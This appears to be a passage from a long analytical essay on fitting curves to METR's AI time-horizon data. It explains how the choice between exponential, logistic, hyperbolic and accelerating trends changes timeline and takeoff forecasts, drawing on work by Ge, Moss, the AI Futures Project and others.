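| Curve | Data used to choose its constants | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | Passes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
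| Two components, both flexible splines | Passes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | Passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

We can learn little from this ranking about the shapes of the curves. The model with two exponential components includes METR's plain exponential as a special case, when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is eight times as large as the plain exponential's because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to match passes and failures, then measured its error in minutes. The single logistic is the only curve whose constants they chose to minimise the error reported in the table. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

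### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The choice between raw and logged horizons matters because the most capable models account for almost all of the squared error in minutes. The predictions in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Model | Measured horizon | Predicted horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.9 | 24 |
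| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 164 minutes | 729 | 0.07 |

A fit that measures error in minutes gives a 20% miss on GPT-5 nearly 800 times the weight of a thirtyfold miss on GPT-2, while a fit that measures error in doublings gives the GPT-2 miss far more weight.

Mean squared error in minutes barely penalizes large proportional misses on short horizons, so a logistic curve with an early ceiling could have the lowest error. A logistic curve that has its inflection point on June 6, 2025 and passes through METR's original figures for o1 (39 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes) levels off at about 3.6 hours. It is only 11% too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 15 seconds instead of four minutes, and GPT-2 less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Across 15 models, those last two misses add only about one squared minute to the mean squared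 error.

The right measure of fit depends on how the errors vary with the horizon. METR's error bars are roughly proportional to the horizon, so GPT-2's is uncertain by seconds and GPT-5's by an hour or more. Least squares on the logarithms, which assumes that all horizons are uncertain by the same factor, matches this pattern much better than least squares in minutes, which assumes that they are uncertain by the same number of minutes. An analyst who cares only about the next few models could still reasonably ignore GPT-2, but should then compare all the curves on recent models alone.

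### What the next models showed

METR had already published a time horizon above 3.6 hours when Ge and colleagues dated their preprint February 9, 2026. Its December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, although the lower bound of the interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. On February 20, METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected to about 12 hours in March.

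By then METR had also enlarged its task set, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to about three hours. With that figure, the same reconstruction puts the ceiling at 4.6 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the ceiling. In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

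The two-component model did better for a while, because its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 before levelling off. That trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about five hours in July 2026. A logistic component can at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast could not have gone much above ten hours. METR's November figures are well above that limit too.

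This episode is the main example in Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He compares it with official forecasts of birth rates and solar power, which year after year showed a steady trend flattening immediately. Every exponential ends, but an analyst with no theory of what will end it has little reason to expect the end now.

For someone in that position, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, seven years before Alexander wrote, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is 7/(7 + t). The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or about 22%.

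That figure depends on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend became steeper around 2024. Counting from two years ago instead of seven raises the chance of another change within two years from 22% to 50%. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the change, so it could be another acceleration.

The time horizons of Opus 4.6 and its successors rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but they are weak evidence against a ceiling of weeks. Horizons might, for example, level off at 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. The best models, with horizons of 27 hours, would then be at 16% of the ceiling and only 16% below the exponential trend. No measurement METR has published is precise enough to detect such a gap.

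Ge and colleagues' curve failed, but their main point, that exponential forecasts are fragile, still holds because a curve with a more distant ceiling still fits the data. The title of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is harder to defend, because *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* states as fact what the paper's analysis shows only to be possible.

### Four trends that fit equally well

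Jonas Moss made a more even comparison in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss built each trend into a Bayesian item response model and so fitted every curve to the same passes and failures, measured in the same way. The model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

Moss tried four trends for the growth of ability. In this model, ability is measured on a logarithmic scale of task length, so a linear trend means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic trend means growth accelerates, a power law in time can speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend levels off.

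Moss scored each shape by estimating how probable it made results left out of the fit. The total scores, on a logarithmic scale, differed by at most about six points, and the shapes predicted success rates with almost equal accuracy. Moss then calculated when each trend would reach 50% horizons of one month and 125 years.

| Trend in ability | One month: average date | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: average date | 125 years: 95% interval |
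|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The three growing trends reach a month-long horizon on average dates within ten months of one another. Their average dates for reaching a 125-year horizon are spread over more than two and a half years. The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold, yet it fits the existing data about as well as the others.

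Moss appears to count a month as about 730 hours, rather than METR's 167 working hours. On the linear trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so a horizon of 167 hours in September 2028 would imply less than one hour in December 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5.2, released that month, was about six hours. On METR's definition, the linear trend would reach one month about nine months earlier, around the end of 2027, but the differences between the curves would remain.

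The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss points out, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The scores mostly measure how well each curve interpolates between known results, which does little to distinguish an exponential from a saturating curve.

A METR researcher objected that Moss had used only models measured on the newer task set. METR's data go back to GPT-2, and the researcher expected the quadratic and saturating trends to fit the older models badly, which would leave the linear trend and a power law that accelerates slightly. Moss refitted all four trends to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of one another. However, the older models added a visible bend that none of the smooth curves fit well.

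This answers the objection as far as the scores go, but it also shows that all four curves may have the wrong shape. A line with a break around the release of o1 looked better by eye, but Moss did not try it because each fit took a long time to run. If the trend has a break, the older models provide little evidence about the current rate, and the analyst must again choose a curve from about two years of data.

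The data did not support growth slower than exponential, though the power-law trend could have described it. Moss also fitted a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date. His Bayesian analysis started from a range of plausible dates, which the data barely changed. METR's data therefore contain almost no information about the date of a singularity, if there is one.

### Curves that reach infinity

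The idea of a singularity in the time horizon has a theoretical basis. METR pointed out in a 2025 paper that an AI system that could do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions whether this applies at a fixed success rate of 50%, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. Extrapolating METR's records of human attempts gives a human success rate of only about 3% on month-long tasks. The true rate is probably higher, since those people had weak incentives to persist. Even so, an AI system could match human experts at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon.

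In August 2025, shortly after METR published its figure for GPT-5, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 looked for a singularity in the data. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted the formula

horizon = A / (T − t)^q,

where T is the date of the singularity and q sets how abruptly the curve rises. With q = 1, the post reported a squared error only a third as large as the exponential's, and larger values of q did better still.

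The comparison was invalid because Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola by least squares in minutes and the exponential by least squares on the logarithms, then compared their errors in minutes, which favoured the hyperbola. When a commenter, gjm, fitted both curves in minutes, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Valentin2026 agreed and added a correction to the top of the post. The table that Ge and colleagues published put METR's exponential at the same disadvantage, and there it fitted worse than a curve with a ceiling.

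Later data have also tested the hyperbola. It predicted a singularity on November 6, 2025 with q = 1, May 6, 2026 with q = 2, and November 15, 2026 with q = 3. Valentin2026 considered values of q above 3 unrealistic. All three dates have passed, and METR's longest measured horizon is still only 27 hours, just over three eight-hour working days.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* made a fairer comparison using Akaike weights, which convert Akaike criterion scores into shares of support that add up to 1. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential received 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, nearly a tie.

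The post then defined the horizon differently, as the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. The hyperbola received 0.99 for this measure. GPT-5's horizon was about four and a half hours on this definition and 2.3 hours on METR's.

The new definition explains most of the difference. The logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises, with height a and slope b for the AI model and height A and slope B for people. The two lines cross where

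ln t = (a − A)/(b − B).

AI models have been more reliable than people on short tasks but have lost reliability faster as tasks get longer, so a is greater than A and b is greater than B. As b falls towards B, the denominator shrinks to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity, so steady improvement in the slope produces a singularity in this measure. According to an addendum to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human slope. METR's 50% horizon for the same model was under five hours.

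The author also warns that the weights are sensitive to which models the analysis includes. The 0.99 is therefore evidence about one comparison with one group of poorly motivated people, and it doesn't show that AI progress in general is hyperbolic.

### How often a winner has emerged

METR, Epoch AI, Ge and colleagues, Moss and the two posts about hyperbolas all compared curves fitted to METR's time horizons. Only METR and Epoch AI reached conclusions that still hold, and neither established which curve is correct. METR ruled out a simple hyperbola and a linear trend in the horizon measured in minutes, and Epoch AI found strong evidence against a single steady exponential since 2023.

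METR's original exponential has also missed, but it predicted too short a time horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues feared it would predict too long a one. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives about eight hours by November 2026. The measured 27 hours is 3.5 times as long, or nearly two more doublings. The tasks are different, and error bars of a factor of two could account for much of the gap.

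The remaining candidates are a steady exponential since about 2024, a curve that is still accelerating, and a logistic with a ceiling well above current horizons. Choosing between them by extending the series would take a long time. Suppose the error bars stay at a factor of two and nine models, spaced one early doubling time apart, follow a logistic curve up to 80% of its ceiling. A test at the 5% significance level would detect the bend only about half the time. If the errors, measured in doublings, were half as large, the test would detect it about 97% of the time.

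### What would separate the curves

More long tasks would shrink the error bars. When METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper end of the error bar for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Extra tasks matter most for the longest time horizons, where a single task can change the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed a 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to eight hours or 20 hours.

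Timing people on long tasks is expensive, however. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with three people each would cost at least $720,000, and METR would have to find 90 programmers able to leave their jobs for a month. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher expected building and timing tasks to get exponentially harder as they got longer, while the results became less meaningful. Few projects of more than 16 hours are self-contained.

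A bend could also come from the tasks rather than the AI models. When the horizons are in doubt, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the models' ability scores instead. If the horizons plateaued but the ability scores did not, that would suggest the plateau came from the conversion into minutes.

Data on compute would help to distinguish a ceiling from a fall in spending. If horizon growth slowed while developers kept multiplying compute at the old rate, that would point to worsening returns. To test the two-component model, researchers could measure the gains from each further increase in reasoning training, which would shrink before the combined curve flattened.

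The easiest way to test these fits is to publish their forecasts for the next few models before anyone measures them. In the ICML version of their paper, Ge and colleagues call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and their own logistic fit is a good example of a forecast that can be tested. It predicted a definite ceiling, and METR published a measurement well above it 11 days after the date of the preprint. A forecast that allows a ceiling at any height, or a singularity at any date, could not fail so quickly, but it also would not help predict the next model's time horizon.

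## What the choice of curve does to timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast combines a current time horizon, a curve and a threshold that stands for some milestone, such as an AI system that can finish a month of work alone. METR's data don't determine which curve is right, so a forecast is reliable only to the extent that a different curve would give a similar date. How much the date changes depends mostly on how far away the threshold is.

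### One starting point, five curves

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A work-month of 167 hours is about six times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. The longest threshold in Moss's comparison of four trends was 125 years, which is 250,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year, or 13.2 doublings away.

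On an exponential, the waiting time is the number of doublings multiplied by 3.6 months. On an accelerating curve, suppose that the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T · (1 − d^n)/(1 − d) months.

The table uses d = 0.9 for the accelerating curve, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The two logistic curves have an early doubling time of 3.6 months. The slower exponential uses the seven-month doubling that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

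| Curve | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year | Months to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 | 47 |
| Accelerating, each doubling 10% shorter | 8.7 | 17 | 27 |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 | 92 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 10 | Never | Never |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours | Never | Never | Never |

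The first two curves reach a work-month within a month of each other, in August and September 2027. An error in the starting point can shift the date by more than that: if the true horizon in November 2026 was 13.5 hours instead of 27, the exponential reaches a work-month 3.6 months later. The two curves are much further apart at 125 work-years, which they reach in early 2029 and late 2030.

The slower doubling time delays every threshold, but only an early ceiling keeps the forecast from ever reaching the nearest one. A logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours is today 27% below the exponential it started on, which is well inside METR's error bars. The difference would soon be detectable, because when the exponential reaches 167 hours, this logistic is at 70, a gap of 2.4 times.

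Acceleration is harder to detect than an early ceiling. The accelerating curve takes about 15 months to reach twice the height of the exponential, and by then the horizons would be roughly 1,000 hours on the accelerating curve and 500 on the exponential. METR has no tasks that long. A forecaster can therefore expect to learn in 2027 whether there is an early ceiling, but may never learn from time horizons alone whether growth was accelerating.

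Small changes to d have large effects at long range:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a work-month | Months to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 8.3 | 21 |
| 10% shorter | 8.7 | 27 |
| 5% shorter | 9.1 | 35 |
| The same | 9.5 | 47 |
| 5% longer | 9.9 | 65 |

### How long a task is long enough?

The far column matters only if the milestone is far away, and forecasters disagree about whether it is. Cotra doubts that time horizons remain meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely split a month-long software project and always split one that takes years. Most long projects may therefore consist of tasks that take a few weeks each.

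On an extreme version of this view, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because breaking up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. If it did work, the choice of curve would hardly matter, because the exponential reaches a 50% horizon of 80 hours after 5.6 months and the accelerating curve after 5.5 months. Consistent success would come later.

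If the milestone instead needs a horizon of many years, the forecast is mostly a statement about d.

### The AI Futures Project's changing model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built an accelerating curve into the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the model's simpler method as extending METR's trend until the horizon is long enough.

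In the accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The group argued that the curve must bend upwards eventually. If an AI system could reliably do tasks that take professionals ten years, it would be odd for it to need four more doublings at the old pace to manage tasks that take 160 years. That is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or that the figure should be 10%.

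The formula is also a poor tool for fitting data, because the time it takes the horizon to become infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With d = 0.9, all the remaining doublings together take ten times as long as the next one. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after three years, whether it starts at 27 hours or at one minute. An AI system with a one-minute horizon would reach 125 work-years only six months after one with a 27-hour horizon, whereas on the exponential it would be more than three years behind. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on what models can do today.

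The blogger titotal criticised the model at length. The group that built it agreed that it should have explained that even its "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially, because the model assumed that AI would speed up AI research. One of the model's authors admitted that the 10% rule was crude and led to extremely short doubling times, but still thought a substantial chance of acceleration towards infinity was reasonable. In the worked example, the doubling time falls to 27 days by the time the horizon reaches 125 work-years.

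In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecast full automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. The new model relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. The shape of the curve depends on a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. At 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, and below 1 it grows faster than exponentially.

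Kwa noted in January 2026 that this one setting could move the date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The group defines an Automated Coder as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A member of the group replied that a factor of exactly 1 gave 2035 with their other settings. A commenter elsewhere got 2042 with the same factor. Even a forecaster who is sure of the curve's shape therefore has to choose the threshold and several other inputs.

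The group came to regard the time horizon as a weak basis for forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreements about acceleration lead to vastly different predictions. They gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

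The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the middle value in the full model, adds three and a half months. In the time-horizon version, raising the threshold from a work-month to 125 work-years adds more than three years.

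The drawback of this approach is that it measures the present less reliably. Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 is based partly on a survey in which Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, and on a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the true uplift were 1.04, the same calculation would give 2030.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
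|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 from the model, 2030 from Eli Lifland, one of its authors |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds of arriving before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

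The April 2026 change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last milestone, which is more demanding than the others, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

The November forecast followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast.

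They then extrapolated several quantities in several ways:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| A straight line through the research judgment of AI models | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
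| An exponential through employees' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The method that lets AI speed up its own improvement gives the earliest date, and a plain exponential gives the latest. Requiring the model to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 gives dates later than February 2027.

The methods that agree on 2027 are not independent, because the same people chose the inputs and most of the measurements come from one company. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their forecast is better informed than the one in April 2025, but a single report has again moved it by more than a year.

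### Forecasting without knowing the curve

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can average over several. The weights have to come mostly from judgment, because Moss's four trends fitted the data about equally well. Someone might give 35% to the 3.6-month exponential, 25% to the accelerating curve, 25% to the seven-month exponential and 15% to the ceiling of 100 hours. The chance of reaching a work-month is then 60% within one year and 85% within two. The chance of reaching 125 work-years is 25% within three years and 60% within four.

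The forecaster should average these probabilities, not the horizons. After 30 months, the accelerating curve predicts a horizon of about 1,800 work-years, while each of the other three predicts at most five. The weighted average is about 440 work-years, far from all four predictions. Averaging the dates doesn't work either, because one of the curves never reaches the target horizon.

An average also covers only the curves that someone thought to include. The AI Futures forecasters therefore adjust their model's results by hand. Brendan Halstead cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Kokotajlo instead became more confident because he got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, but the group conceded that its existing views might have subconsciously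 influenced such guesses.

Back-testing means asking what a method would have predicted in the past. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, at about 5.3 hours. Extending that by a year gives three forecasts for November 2026:

- 19 hours with the doubling time since 2019 (196 days)
- 37 hours with the doubling time since 2023 (131 days)
- 92 hours with the doubling time since 2024 (89 days)

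The measured figure of 27 hours lies between the first two. The steepest trend, which was based on the most recent data, was off by more than a factor of three. But METR had since changed its tasks, and one year is a short test. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months also implies that a leading model in November 2025 would have measured under three hours on the new scale, so the starting value may have been too high.

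Forecasts can also start from compute and electricity. Companies plan large data centres and their power plants years in advance, so outsiders can estimate growth over the next two years better than growth after that. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the build-up cannot continue at the current rate much past 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars. Using OpenAI's projections, Whitfill and colleagues found that month-long horizons at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

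In the worked example, suppose slower growth in compute lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months. A slowdown at the start of 2030 moves the 125-work-year date from about four years away to just under five, and one at the start of 2028 moves it to nearly seven. Neither changes the work-month date, because the exponential reaches a work-month in 2027, before either slowdown.

These limits are loose because they apply to the compute companies use, not to the capability they get from it. The same post points out that growth in time horizons sped up in 2024 even though growth in compute spending did not. New training methods may speed it up again.

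Lindy's law requires none of this knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is a years old will last more than t further years exactly when that share is below a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). Alexander illustrates the idea on Astral Codex Ten with two geysers. A visitor should expect an eruption within the hour from one that erupted ten minutes ago, but not from one that last erupted 100,000 years ago.

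With Alexander's starting date of 2019, the trend has a 90% chance of lasting the 9.5 months it needs to reach a work-month and a 64% chance of lasting the 47 months it needs to reach 125 work-years. If the starting date is instead around 2024, when the steeper growth began, the chances are about 72% and 34%.

The rule has other weaknesses. Alexander says that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but seven years is the median under this formula, and the average is infinite. He admits that he doesn't know what the rule's assumption that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution means for AI. People also don't look at a trend at a random moment, because they start asking when it will end only once it has run long enough to become famous. Alexander offers the rule to people who treat AI as a black box, and thinks that anyone who understands the process should model it instead.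 The rule is mainly useful for checking a confident claim that the trend is about to stop, since it puts the chance of a change in any given year at about 12%, or a third if the trend is counted from 2024.

### How past forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. In March, after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure them.

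METR's November figure was much closer to the first forecast. The new tasks are harder and may give shorter horizons than the old ones would have, so this doesn't prove the March guess wrong. But by METR's count, a forecaster who replaced a trend with one noisy measurement did worse than the trend. In late 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave an average chance of 68% that horizons would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that they would pass 32 hours. Those estimates also look reasonable.

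*METR Time Horizons* made the opposite forecast, and the slowdown it predicted for 2026 has not appeared. Its prediction of a full return to the seven-month doubling time in 2027 is still open. A commenter on the post found some support for a return to that pace in Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, which lay roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, although the model's 50% horizon was far above the earlier trend.

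Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By August, the group put the range at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

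Most forecasts were too slow, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
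| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who predicted the slowest AI progress. AI researchers did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment have been right so far.

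Todd attributes his forecasting misses partly to his choice of trend. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how scores move along an S-curve. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%.

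This record favours extrapolation over the main alternatives offered at the time. Forecasters who expected an early ceiling, a return to the slower rate, or a singularity in the horizon by 2026 were wrong. The record is weaker support for extrapolation as a general method. Todd's questions all cover the same 18 months, and the same improvements in AI models pushed nearly all the answers in the same direction, so a dozen successes for the faster trend are little more evidence than one. Extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2023 would have missed the speed-up in 2024. The data contain only one such break, too few to estimate how often they happen.

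Most of the scored forecasts were also for dates less than two years ahead. Over that span, the exponential and the accelerating curve in the worked example are hard to tell apart, so a good record on those forecasts is almost no evidence about which curve will be accurate at 125 work-years.

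## What the choice of curve does to takeoff forecasts

Takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI will improve after AI systems take over AI research. Timeline forecasts mostly extend a trend that human researchers produced, but during a takeoff AI does the research that improves it, so each improvement changes the pace of the next. Whether progress explodes, stays steady or slows down depends largely on one exponent, and estimates of it fall on both sides of the critical value.

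### The feedback equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, in units such that doubling A lets a company run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. If those AI researchers do all the work and the number of chips is fixed, the simplest equation for progress is

dA/dt = A^(1+ε).

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^ε. The growth rate rises with A if ε is positive, stays constant if ε is zero and falls if ε is negative. Starting from A = 1, the solution is

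A(t) = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε),

which becomes e^t as ε approaches 0. With ε = 0.5, the expression in brackets reaches zero at t = 2, and A becomes infinite at that moment, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. With ε = −0.5, the solution is (1 + t/2)², a power law in time.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If every doubling takes 10% less time, as in the AI Futures Project's first timelines model, then ε = 0.15. In the table below, the first doubling takes six months.

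| ε | Years until A has grown 32-fold | 1,000-fold | A million-fold | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 years |
| 0.15 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 years |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | Never |
| −0.15 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 32 | Never |
| −0.5 | 5.6 | 37 | About 1,200 | Never |

Changing ε from 0.15 to −0.15 delays the 32-fold improvement by a year and the million-fold improvement by more than 27 years. With a positive ε, progress accelerates until something outside the equation stops it, such as the physical limits of the chips.

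### From ε to the returns to research

Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into progress, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ.

I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. If AI researchers do all the work, I is proportional to A, and substituting A for I gives

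ε = λ − β = β(r − 1), where r = λ/β.

The ratio r is called the returns to research effort. As long as β is positive, r above 1 gives a singularity, r = 1 gives an exponential, and r below 1 gives a power law in time. For example, if β is 0.75, ε = 0.15 corresponds to r = 1.2.

When research effort and software both grow exponentially, r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort eventually doubles the software twice, which quadruples the AI workforce, so the workforce grows by a larger factor than the effort did. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of effort raises the workforce by only 41%, and progress slows unless humans or new chips make up the difference.

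r depends on the scale used for A. Replacing A with its square root would halve r without changing any fact about the software. Erdil and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether an efficiency measure, its logarithm or its exponential is the right A. For the takeoff threshold to be r = 1, A has to measure the number of AI researchers. This requirement answers part of Lewis's objection to capability scales, but a better model offers more than extra copies of an existing one, and there is no agreed way to convert an improvement in quality into a number of copies.

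### What the estimates of r rest on

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. The result depends heavily on what counts as input. If software efficiency doubled 1.6 times a year while a company's research staff doubled once a year and its compute for experiments doubled twice a year, r would be 1.6 with staff as the input and 0.8 with compute as the input.

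| Assumption about research | Estimated r | Value of r needed for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 1.6 | 1 |
| Labour and compute matter equally, and better software stretches both | 1.07 | 1 |
| Labour and compute matter equally, and better software adds only labour | 1.07 | 2 |

The same records imply a clear explosion, a borderline case or a slowdown. In the last row, the number of chips is fixed, so doubling the AI workforce raises the total research input by only 41%. To compensate, r has to be twice as high. The second row is more realistic if efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and the third is more realistic if researchers have to test their ideas on full-sized models.

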